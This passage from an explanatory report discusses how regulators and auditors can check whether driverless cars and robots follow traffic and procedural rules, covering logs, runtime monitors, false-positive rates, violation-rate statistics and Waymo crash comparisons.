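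These requests cover nearly every row of the table of records above and reach back three years. Neither six months of storage nor Temel's 24 hours of full detail would be enough to answer them. The requests also leave much of the selection and interpretation to Waymo, which supplies the incidents it knows of and explains why each car acted as it did. NHTSA does not ask for the source code or the trained networks themselves. An auditor with the complete logs could run a monitor over every encounter with a bus and find violations that nobody had reported.

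With access to code and staff, an auditor can run the software on new situations, for example by editing the images so that the stop arm stays folded, and can ask the engineers why the specification says "arm". Staff may also know things that no document mentions, such as a problem the team discussed and decided not to fix. The disadvantages are cost, the risk of exposing confidential information, and a shortage of people who could interpret the evidence. For most audits, it seems reasonable to start with outcomes and logs, and to ask for code and interviews if these don't show the cause.

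### What regulators check

In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a defect. Companies must also file incident reports, which a later section covers. The federal standards do not test whether a driverless car obeys state traffic law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members build most of the vehicles sold in the country, argues in comments to NHTSA that federal standards cannot simply incorporate traffic laws. It says that states and localities write these laws, which often call for judgement, while a federal standard has to be objective and measurable. The argument is sound for federal standards, but it doesn't rule out checking a car against the Texas school bus law, which companies that run cars in Texas have to make them follow anyway.

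Many other countries use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The UN rules of June 2026 come in two versions to suit both systems. Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, and a similar global technical regulation is for a second group of countries that includes the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer's main duties are to have an audited safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks), show that its simulators and other test environments are credible, demonstrate compliance with traffic rules, and monitor its cars in use. It must also supply a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the drafts rely more on these procedures, arguments and monitoring than on strict tests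 with a pass mark.

As of late 2026, the UN rules have had little practical effect. UN News expected them to enter into force within about a month. But GlobalAutoRegs gives 20 October as the expected start date for four other UN regulations adopted in March, and a similar delay would take No. 185 into early 2027. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the global technical regulation has effect only through each country's own rules. A country that decides it cannot adopt the text must tell the UN forum why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

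The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under the text on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must have a safety management system and report data from cars in use to the authorities, who also assess the safety concept and the test results, including those from simulation. For other robots, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, for at least six months according to Temel. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

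The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to treating rule-following as a condition of approval. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Regulators can demand information, including logs, require people to attend interviews and, with a warrant, search premises. Giving them false information about safety is an offence. Ministers say they aim to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how often regulators will use these powers.

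The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that an audit of a company's procedures depends on the auditor's judgement and sets no minimum level of safety. The objection is fair, because a company could have excellent procedures for reviewing its specification and still write "arm". The alliance adds that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases to the depth envisaged in the UN text, but it still urged the United States to vote for the text. Self-certification is also weak, because the regulator usually learns of a problem only after the cars have been on the road. A review beforehand could catch some errors before any child is at risk.

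### Confidentiality

Companies want to limit access for several reasons. The alliance says that a safety case reveals design choices that took years of investment, and that each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak. A reviewer who has seen one company's system might also judge a competitor's by it. In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's documents, so an engineer's frank note about a hazard could become evidence against the company. The alliance wants the law to prevent that use. It also wants regulators to ask for the minimum they need, sign confidentiality agreements and publish only redacted versions.

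Recording also raises privacy concerns. The alliance complains that the UN draft lets "authorized entities" read a car's stored data without defining who they are or what legal process they must follow. Winkle and colleagues expected that investigating a care robot would require video and voice recordings from inside the home, which makes the problem more acute.

Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason not to publish source code, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a regulator who is legally bound to keep it confidential. It also doesn't justify withholding simple counts. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo, Tesla and five other companies refused to tell a US senator how often remote staff help their cars. That number would reveal little about how the software works, though it might embarrass a company whose cars need a lot of help. The worry about lawsuits deserves more sympathy,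 because engineers who fear them may stop writing hazards down. There is a precedent in aviation, where US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages.

Cryptography offers a way to prove some things about a program without showing it to anyone. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose this for automated decisions in general. For a driverless car it might work as follows:

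1. Before the drive, the company publishes a commitment, which is a hash of its program combined with a secret random number. The commitment reveals nothing about the program, but the company can no longer substitute another one.
2. The car commits to its recorded inputs in the same way.
3. After a dispute, the company produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed program, given the committed inputs, produces the recorded commands and that these satisfy a published formula.
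4. The auditor checks the proof with ordinary software.

The auditor learns that the program followed the rule on that occasion and that the company did not swap programs afterwards, but sees neither the code nor the images. Producing such proofs takes far more computing than running the program. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Proofs probably take less computing now, but a car's planner may run ten times a second, so the method is better suited to checking a few disputed seconds than whole journeys.

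The proof also relies on the formula and the inputs being correct. It would not reveal a mistake in the specification, such as "arm", so the auditor still needs to read that document. The commitment in step 1 is useful even without the other steps, and takes almost no effort. If companies filed a hash of every software release with the regulator, an auditor could confirm years later that the program on the replay machine is the one that was in the car.

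## Deciding whether a recorded action broke a rule

An auditor with the records still has to compare them with the rule. A fleet's logs may hold thousands of encounters with school buses, too many for people to watch, so a program called a monitor usually does the first pass. It checks each recorded encounter and reports whether the car followed the rule.

### Following a rule through a trace

A monitor for the Texas school bus rule needs four states. It starts in "no duty" and moves to "must stop" when the rule's premise becomes true. It moves to "must wait" once the car has stopped, and returns to "no duty" when one of the three events in the statute releases the car. If the car passes the bus during "must stop", or moves during "must wait", the monitor enters "broken". On the earlier invented trace of a car that sets off too soon, it works like this:

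| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed (m/s) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bus signal | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| State | must stop | must stop | must wait | must wait | must wait | broken |
| Verdict | not yet decided | not yet decided | not yet decided | not yet decided | not yet decided | broken |

The verdict at second 5 is final because nothing that happens later can undo the early start. If the car had waited until the signal went off at second 7, the verdict would have become "kept" at that point. "Not yet decided" is also the right verdict for a recording that ends at second 4 with the car still waiting, where a monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the rule as kept or broken without enough evidence for either.

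For some rules, one of the final verdicts can't be reached until the drive ends. A car can break "always keep a gap of at least 10 metres" at any moment, but nobody can say that it has kept the rule until the drive is over. With "stop eventually", it is a violation that can't be confirmed before the end, because the car could still stop later. A deadline allows a violation to be confirmed as soon as it passes, which is another reason to put deadlines in a specification.

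Judging an action afterwards is easier than judging it live because the whole recording is available. If a van hides most of a stationary vehicle at second 0, and the monitor can see only at second 1 that the vehicle is a school bus, it can go back and apply the school bus rule from second 0. A monitor running in the car has only the data recorded so far. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, give the example of a car that moves to the right. It may be changing lanes or starting an illegal overtake, and its motion so far looks the same either way.

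Monitoring during operation can take three forms. The first uses only what has already happened. The second also uses an autonomous car's planned path, so it can warn of a violation before it occurs. The third adds forecasts of what other road users will do, which gives the earliest warning, but its verdicts change whenever the forecasts change. Forecasts are useful for preventing violations, but an auditor's verdict should be based on what happened.

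### A monitor for Chinese traffic law

*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the most complete public example, a monitor built from the traffic chapter of a Chinese road safety regulation. Of the chapter's 49 articles, 25 concern how people drive motor vehicles. Yu and colleagues split those 25 into 93 narrower rules, then tested the monitor on six articles that cover speed, following distance, lane lines, lane changes, traffic lights and left turns.

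Each rule has a trigger, a version of its premise that the monitor can check continuously. For example, the 50-metre following distance applies when the car is on the main carriageway of a highway, is travelling below 100 km/h and has a vehicle ahead in its lane. Nesting the triggers saves computation. An overtake contains two lane changes, and the car overlaps a lane line during each one, so the monitor checks the lane-change rule only when the car overlaps a line.

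Three of the six articles use vague words, such as "impede" in a ban on lane changes that impede other vehicles. Yu and colleagues used recordings of human drivers to set thresholds for these words, on the principle that a manoeuvre should not risk a crash or make another driver change behaviour. For instance, they counted another driver as disturbed if that driver's vehicle decelerated at more than 0.7 metres per second squared.

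| What the law restricts | Threshold | Recordings behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the lane line | At most 6 seconds | 1,753 complete lane changes, 99% of which took no longer |
| Impeding the vehicle ahead in a lane change | At least 1.8 seconds from a collision | 1,015 lane changes behind a slower vehicle |
| Impeding the vehicle behind in a lane change | At least 13.6 metres at equal speeds, and 3.4 metres more for each metre per second by which the vehicle behind is faster, up to 50 metres | 767 lane changes |
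| Interfering with oncoming traffic in a left turn | At least 3.4 seconds between the two vehicles' arrival times | 341 left turns ahead of oncoming vehicles |

They then ran the monitor on drone recordings of human drivers, covering about 54,000 vehicle paths on congested highways and 31,000 paths of road users at four city intersections.

| Rule | Times it applied | Share broken |
|---|---|---|
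| Speed limits, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 95.06% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 84.46% |
| Lane changes | 3,729 | 19.25% |
| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 9.91% |
| Driving on the lane line | 4,181 | 4.04% |
| Right of way in left turns | 5,467 | 1.85% |

The first two figures mostly reflect congestion. On highways with two lanes in each direction, the law sets a minimum speed of 100 km/h for the left lane, and nobody can drive that fast in a traffic jam. Of the 1,288 traffic-light violations, 545 were vehicles running a red light and 218 were vehicles running a yellow one. The other 525 were vehicles on the stop line while the light was yellow or red, which is a much smaller fault.

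Most drivers would accept thresholds taken from ordinary driving as fair. But these thresholds can't expose a bad habit that most drivers share, because the habit sets the threshold. They also depend on how the recordings are analysed. In their 2022 paper, Yu and colleagues used the same highway recordings but arrived at a threshold of 2.3 seconds from a collision, instead of the later 1.8. A lane change at 2 seconds would therefore have been illegal under the earlier threshold and legal under the later one. Yu and colleagues say that government agencies and others should help decide the final values.

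Yu and colleagues also installed the monitor in a self-driving vehicle from the truck maker FAW Jiefang and staged three violations on a test road. The monitor detected all three, with a computing time of about 1.3 milliseconds. In one case, it reported the violation six seconds after the vehicle began to drive along a lane line. The test shows that the monitor is fast enough to run on board, but three staged violations provide little evidence of how often it would be wrong in traffic.

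### Robots that follow a procedure

Many robots have to carry out steps in the right order, so their monitors check the order of events instead of distances and speeds. *Varanus* (Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq, 2025) presents a tool that checks a robot's events against a formal model written in Communicating Sequential Processes, a language for describing which sequences of events are allowed. The monitor tracks the model's current state. If the model allows the robot's next event in that state, the monitor moves on. Otherwise, it reports a failure and lists the events that would have been allowed.

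Their example is a simulated rover that inspects five points in a nuclear waste store. It has to inspect every point at least once, and if it detects high radiation it must abandon the mission and return to the entrance. After the events "start mission", "inspect point 2" and "radiation red", the model therefore allows only "move to the entrance". A recording of 243 events from a normal mission passed. Luckcuck and colleagues then put three faults into the recording, and Varanus caught each one:

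- the rover carried on after a red radiation reading (caught at event 51);
- it moved to a point before the command to inspect it (event 49);
- it received a command to inspect point 3 but moved to point 5 (event 121).

Each event took about 0.0004 seconds to check. All the checks used saved recordings because connecting the tool to the running simulation was difficult.

A robot's log often contains events that aren't in the model. In strict mode, Varanus treats any such event as a failure, which is right if the model is complete. In permissive mode, which was used for the rover, it ignores them. This avoids false alarms about harmless messages, but a rover that did something dangerous would pass if that event wasn't in the model. The model can also be stricter than the written requirements. The requirements mention only high radiation, but the model also requires the rover to turn back at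 a medium reading. If the rover fails to turn back at a medium reading, an auditor should check the requirements before calling it a violation.

Varanus treats every event in the log as true. If the log contains "grasped the needle", the monitor doesn't check whether the gripper is holding one. *RobAuditor* (Kenghagho K., Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such checks for robots that test whether medical products are sterile, which involves handling needles, flexible tubes and transparent containers. The system chooses among several checking programs according to the action, the object and the sensors available. One program might use touch sensors, another the positions of the gripper's joints, and a third a comparison between the camera image and a simulation of how the scene should look. Each returns a decision, a confidence, an explanation and, after a failure,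 a recovery plan. In one demonstration, a person unexpectedly moved a canister and the grasp failed. RobAuditor reported the failure, and the robot carried out the recovery plan and finished the task.

To judge a multi-step task, RobAuditor multiplies together the probabilities that each step succeeded, and reports success if the product is above 0.5. Ten steps with a probability of 0.93 each give 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48, so it would report a failure even though each step on its own probably succeeded. Multiplying makes sense if one failed step ruins the test, but it assumes that errors in different steps are independent. The probabilities also come partly from the judgement of the people who wrote the checking programs, a weakness that Kenghagho K. and colleagues acknowledge. They tried the method on three robot platforms but did not measure how often its verdicts were wrong.

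### When the robot is its own witness

If a car mistakes a school bus for a parked lorry, the condition that triggers the rule is never met in its log, so the monitor stays in "no duty" while the car drives past. The monitor would therefore record no violations of this rule for a car that never recognised school buses.

Yu and colleagues' violation rates avoid this circularity because drones recorded the traffic from above. But the monitor in their test vehicle got its information from the vehicle's own driving system. Some proofs have the same limitation. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues use a method that can show that a decision-making program never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They note that the program's beliefs may be incorrect.

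The auditor therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the car's perception. The auditor can start by comparing the positions of cars and buses over time. Whenever a car came close to a stopped school bus, the car's log should contain a bus, and any encounter missing from the log is worth investigating. Video from the bus can then show whether its signal was on. A map from another supplier can show whether the road had a left-turn lane or two separate roadways, though roadworks may have made it out of date. Witnesses may misremember the signal, but if a complaint includes a time and a place, the auditor can use them to find the right recording.

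Roadside cameras also provide independent evidence, but only where someone has installed them. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which nearby vehicles detect each other's violations and report them to the authorities. That would cover more roads, although two cars with the same perception software might both fail to detect the same bus.

A slower, more accurate program can also search the car's raw images for the bus afterwards. This works only if the company kept the images and the camera captured the bus. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes a recording system for laboratory robots that includes RobAuditor and stores sensor data alongside the robot's beliefs so that people can compare the two.

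It also helps to keep the robot's conclusions from whoever is judging it. In *RoboAuto* (2026), an AI system writes programs for a robot, and each program prints its own verdict after every stage of a task. A separate AI auditor watches videos of the runs and decides whether each stage succeeded. It is instructed not to read the measurements made by the system that wrote the program. Human reviewers of a school bus encounter could likewise watch the video before they see how the car classified the bus.

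### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

A monitor can also check whether a proof still applies. The proofs described earlier hold only if their equations match how the world behaves. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a monitor from the model used in the proof, and the monitor checks during operation that the machine still fits that model.

Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. Its controller measures the amount of water x and sets the flow f, where a negative flow drains the tank. It runs again after at most ε seconds. They proved that the water never exceeds the maximum m if every choice satisfies

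−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, it now contains 9, and the controller runs at least once every 2 seconds. The largest safe flow is (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 litres per second. If the controller outputs 0.8 litres per second, the monitor rejects that value and switches to a fallback action that Mitsch and Platzer have proved safe. The switch happens before any extra water flows, and it works even if nobody has verified the controller. For this reason, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes using the method around learned controllers.

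The monitor also checks that the tank behaves as the model predicts. If the controller chooses 0.4 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.8 litres after 2 seconds. A reading of 9.95 means that water is entering from somewhere else or that the sensor is wrong. The tank hasn't overflowed, but the proof no longer applies, so the monitor again triggers the fallback. The fallback is certain to work only if the real tank differs from the model by no more than a known amount, because an unlimited leak into the tank could make it overflow whatever the controller did.

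Others have applied the method to vehicles and robots. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) combines it with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distances a self-driving car should keep. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the program that runs on the machine and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware.

Assumptions about people can be checked in a similar way. Ferrando and colleagues verified a cruise control program that receives four yes/no inputs, including whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Assuming that no driver does both at once cuts the possible inputs at each step from 16 to 12, which makes the proof easier. A real driver might press both pedals, so they also generate a monitor from the same environment description they use in the proof. The monitor reports any input that the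 proof left out.

These monitors still rely on sensors, so they would miss a school bus that the car never detected, since an empty road is consistent with the equations. They could detect brakes that are weaker than the model assumes, because the measured speed would fall too slowly. An alarm means that the auditor can no longer cite the proof as evidence that the car followed the policy, but the car may still have kept every rule.

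### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a fleet meets stopped school buses 100,000 times and breaks the rule in 100 of those encounters. The monitor flags 99 per cent of violations (its sensitivity) and passes 99 per cent of lawful encounters (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Rule kept | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

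Only 99 of the 1,098 flags (9 per cent) are correct. The AI grader in the household robot example also raised mostly false flags because lawful runs outnumbered violations, by 19 to 1. Here the ratio is 999 to 1, so the monitor raises mostly false flags even though it is much more accurate than the grader.

Yu and colleagues' threshold for the vehicle behind in a lane change has a similar problem. On the 767 lane changes they used to set it, the threshold missed 8 violations and wrongly flagged 160 lawful manoeuvres. They report a false-positive rate of 24 per cent, which implies that more than half of the flags were false. That is a lot for a monitor intended for government regulation, where they say false accusations matter more than missed violations.

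Raising the specificity to 99.9 per cent would cut the false flags in the school bus example from 999 to about 100. Adding a second monitor instead could cut them further. If it were as accurate as the original monitor and their errors were independent, the two would agree on about 98 real violations and 10 false flags. But monitors that read the same list of objects will often make the same mistakes, so the second should use different evidence, such as the bus's video.

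### Human review

People can review all 1,098 flags in about 55 hours at three minutes each, which is feasible for a company or a regulator. The reviewers should be able to answer "cannot tell", and two of them should judge the same clips independently, as with the graders of household robots.

Unflagged encounters are harder to deal with, because nobody knows the monitor's true sensitivity in advance. If it were 50 per cent instead of 99, the monitor would miss 50 violations, but flags would fall only from 1,098 to 1,049, a difference an auditor could easily overlook. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged encounters would have a 60 per cent chance of containing none of the 50 missed violations.

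Reviewers should therefore look first where missed violations are most likely, such as encounters that the car passed by a very small margin or where its log disagrees with an outside record. They should also check a random sample, to catch kinds of error that nobody has thought of. Mixing flagged and unflagged clips without labeling them keeps the monitor's verdict from influencing the reviewers.

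Auditors can also measure sensitivity directly by planting violations, as Luckcuck and colleagues did with the rover. They could take recordings of cars that waited correctly and alter them so that the cars set off early. If they plant 300 violations and the monitor catches them all, the 3/n rule gives a sensitivity of at least 99 per cent for violations of that kind. Real violations may be harder to detect, especially if they begin with a perception error that the altered recordings don't contain.

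### Necessary violations

Some flags that survive review will be violations that most people would excuse, such as a car crossing a solid line to get round a lorry that has broken down in a narrow street. Yu and colleagues suggest a future module that would cancel some violations after considering the traffic around the car, so that the car's planner isn't stuck with rules it can't satisfy. For an audit, though, it is better to keep the violation in the record and add the reason, because nobody can review a violation that has been cancelled.

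The verdict would then be "broken, with a claimed justification", and a reviewer would ask:

- Was the obstacle really there, according to evidence other than the car's own beliefs?
- Could the car have waited, or taken another lawful route?
- Did it cross the line no further and for no longer than it needed to?
- Did it keep the more important rules, such as giving way to oncoming traffic?
- Does the policy allow this exception, or did the company add it?

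The first question matters because a car may break a rule by swerving around an obstacle that its perception system detected by mistake. The planner's choice was reasonable given its input, but the violation was unnecessary, and the fault lies in the perception system.

The second question is often the hardest. The slow drivers on the Chinese highways had no lawful alternative, since driving at 100 km/h in a traffic jam would have caused a crash. Their short following distances are harder to judge. Each driver could have dropped back to 50 metres, but other cars would probably have moved into the gap. The car behind the lorry could have waited, perhaps for an hour. The people who write the policy should decide how long it should wait, and the reviewer should refer the question to them if the policy doesn't cover it.

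Auditors should count excused violations separately instead of dropping them. Crossing a solid line once to pass a broken-down lorry is unremarkable. But if a fleet crosses the same line every morning because of deliveries to a shop, the company could send its cars down another street.

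## Estimating how often a fleet breaks a rule

A count of confirmed violations can mislead by itself. San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and 4,131 more by 17 July 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). That is about 11 a day in 2025 and 21 a day in 2026. Waymo's cars may have started parking worse, but the number of tickets would also have risen if the cars had made more trips or the city had sent out more parking officers.

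To separate these explanations, the auditor needs the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the rule applied:

rate = violations ÷ exposure

For parking, the exposure might be the number of times a car stopped at the kerb.

### Why miles are a poor measure

Companies usually publish miles driven, which works for a rule that applies nearly all the time, such as a speed limit. It works badly for a rule that seldom applies, as two invented fleets show:

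| | Drives mostly at night | Drives mostly in school hours |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Encounters with stopped school buses | 100 | 4,000 |
| Violations | 2 | 2 |
| Violations per million miles | 2 | 2 |
| Violations per 1,000 encounters | 20 | 0.5 |

The fleets have the same violation rate per mile, but the night fleet breaks the rule 40 times as often when it meets a school bus. The rate per mile would also fall every summer, because the cars keep driving while schools are closed.

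Comparing violations per vehicle can also mislead, because some vehicles encounter stopped school buses more often than others. School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* reports that in Austin one in four Waymo cars illegally passed a school bus, against one in 263 ordinary vehicles, making Waymo's rate per vehicle 65 times higher. But a robotaxi may be on the road all day, while many private cars are parked for most of it. If each robotaxi met 20 times as many stopped buses as an ordinary car, Waymo's rate per encounter would be about three times that of ordinary vehicles.

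### Where the counts come from

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The company's monitoring | Violations and exposure found in the cars' logs | Anything the cars failed to detect |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes above a certain severity | Violations without a crash |
| California's reports | Collisions, miles, stranded cars and some system failures | Most violations of traffic rules |
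| Police notices and citations | Violations that an officer or camera recorded | Violations nobody saw, and exposure |
| Insurance claims | Damage and injuries for which someone sought payment | Violations that cost nobody anything |
| Cameras owned by others | One kind of violation, wherever there is a camera | Other rules and other places |

Only the company can easily supply both numbers in the fraction. However, both will omit any bus that its cars failed to recognise, and false alarms from its monitor can inflate the count of violations.

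The main federal source is a crash-reporting order from NHTSA. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash if its driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of these results:

- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag opened;
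- a vehicle had to be towed away.

The company must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. It must still report some crashes below that amount, including those with no other vehicle involved. It does not have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything.

The order runs until April 2028, and its current version took effect in June 2025. Before then, companies had to report every crash of a driverless car, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, so a fall in reports after that date may only reflect the new threshold. Some crashes may also go unreported. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, wrote in the title of its statement *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the revision "misses chance to address underreporting". In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry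 into compliance with the order, according to its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies there used to report "disengagements", which were occasions when a test driver or the system itself switched off the autonomous mode. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes what replaced them. Companies now report collisions, miles driven, certain system failures, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. For test vehicles, they also report hard braking on faster roads. Companies with a permit for regular service had to file their first quarterly reports by 30 September, under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). (The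 DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

These definitions affect the totals. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Under the new rules, a stop that ended with the car driving on by itself would not count as an immobilization.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The notice carries no set penalty, but a manufacturer that doesn't forward it can lose its permit. The California State Assembly points out that the police need not send the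 department a copy, so the department might never learn of a notice that the manufacturer didn't forward.

Cameras owned by others avoid this reliance on the company. The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Software flags possible violations, a contractor's staff screen the clips, and the district's police decide which are real and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner (Fox 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. Officials found the violations only when an incident in Georgia prompted them to go back through their video (Fox 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The cameras don't record how often a Waymo car met a bus and waited, which only Waymo is likely to know.

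Even with good sources, the counts of violations and encounters must cover the same place and time. In a letter to NHTSA, Austin ISD (the school district) put Waymo's violations at 1.5 a week, and Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters weekly. The violations are from Austin alone and the encounters are from the whole country, so dividing one by the other would make the rate look too low.

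### Comparing two versions of the software

Suppose a company records 12 violations in 400,000 encounters with stopped school buses, changes its software, and then records 4 in 200,000. The rate has fallen by a third, from 3 per 100,000 encounters to 2.

If the change had no effect, each of the 16 violations had a one-in-three chance of falling in the later period, because that period contains a third of the encounters. The chance that four or fewer would fall there is

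Σ C(16, k) × (1/3)ᵏ × (2/3)¹⁶⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4, ≈ 0.34

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose k violations out of 16. So if nothing had changed, a split at least this favourable would still arise about 34 per cent of the time. The matching 95 per cent interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of 84 per cent to a rise of 120 per cent.

A bigger improvement would have been easier to detect:

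| Violations in the later 200,000 encounters | Chance of a split this favourable if nothing had changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 34% |

More driving with the new software may not be enough to show whether the two versions' violation rates differ. Suppose the company learned that the new software's rate was exactly 2 violations per 100,000 encounters. At that rate, the old software would have produced 8 violations on average in its 400,000 encounters, and 12 or more about 11 per cent of the time by chance. The old version's rate would remain uncertain because the company no longer uses that version and so can't collect more data on it.

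If the rates stayed at 3 and 2, bringing the 34 per cent down to about 5 would require both periods to be about six times as long, with 2.4 million encounters before the change and 1.2 million after it. But counts vary by chance, so to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of this size, the company would need about 4.7 million encounters before and 2.3 million after. At 5,000 encounters a week, the later period alone would last almost nine years. In practice the company would need other evidence, such as results from running both versions on the same recorded encounters.

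The calculation also assumes that only the software changed. A fleet may have moved into a new city between the two periods, or its monitor may have improved. Companies tend to change software after an unusually bad run, so the next period will usually look better even if the change did nothing.

### Waymo's crashes and human benchmarks

Crash rates are easier to compare than violation rates because human drivers' crashes appear in police records. Miles are also a reasonable measure of exposure, since a crash can happen almost anywhere.

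*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study by Waymo's researchers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. Waymo's rates were significantly lower than the human benchmark for crashes with any injury, with a serious injury or death, and with an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate for these collisions was 96 per cent lower than the benchmark when counting those with an injury (95 per cent interval: 87 to 99) and 91 per cent lower when counting those with an airbag deployment (76 to 98).

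To build the benchmark, the researchers started with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. They kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo used, which excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also counted every 68 reported injury crashes as 100, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

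Waymo has since updated the figures to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, whereas the benchmark predicts about 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to nine, which would still be 85 per cent below the benchmark.

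These comparisons are open to criticism because Waymo's own staff produced them. Waymo replies that it uses public crash reports so that others can repeat the analysis. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, have since made their own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent, so comparing all of a company's reported crashes with police records would be misleading. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo for its mileage.

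Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent lower rate of injury crashes there. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's benchmark includes the corrections for location and unreported crashes. They therefore don't contradict each other, but they show how much the percentage depends on such choices.

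The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix New Media) lists further limits of the institute's study in *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven with no passenger, which leaves fewer people to injure. This matters less for airbag deployments, and Waymo's own figures show the same 82 per cent reduction in deployments as in injuries. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, so some of the difference in severity may come from slower roads. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

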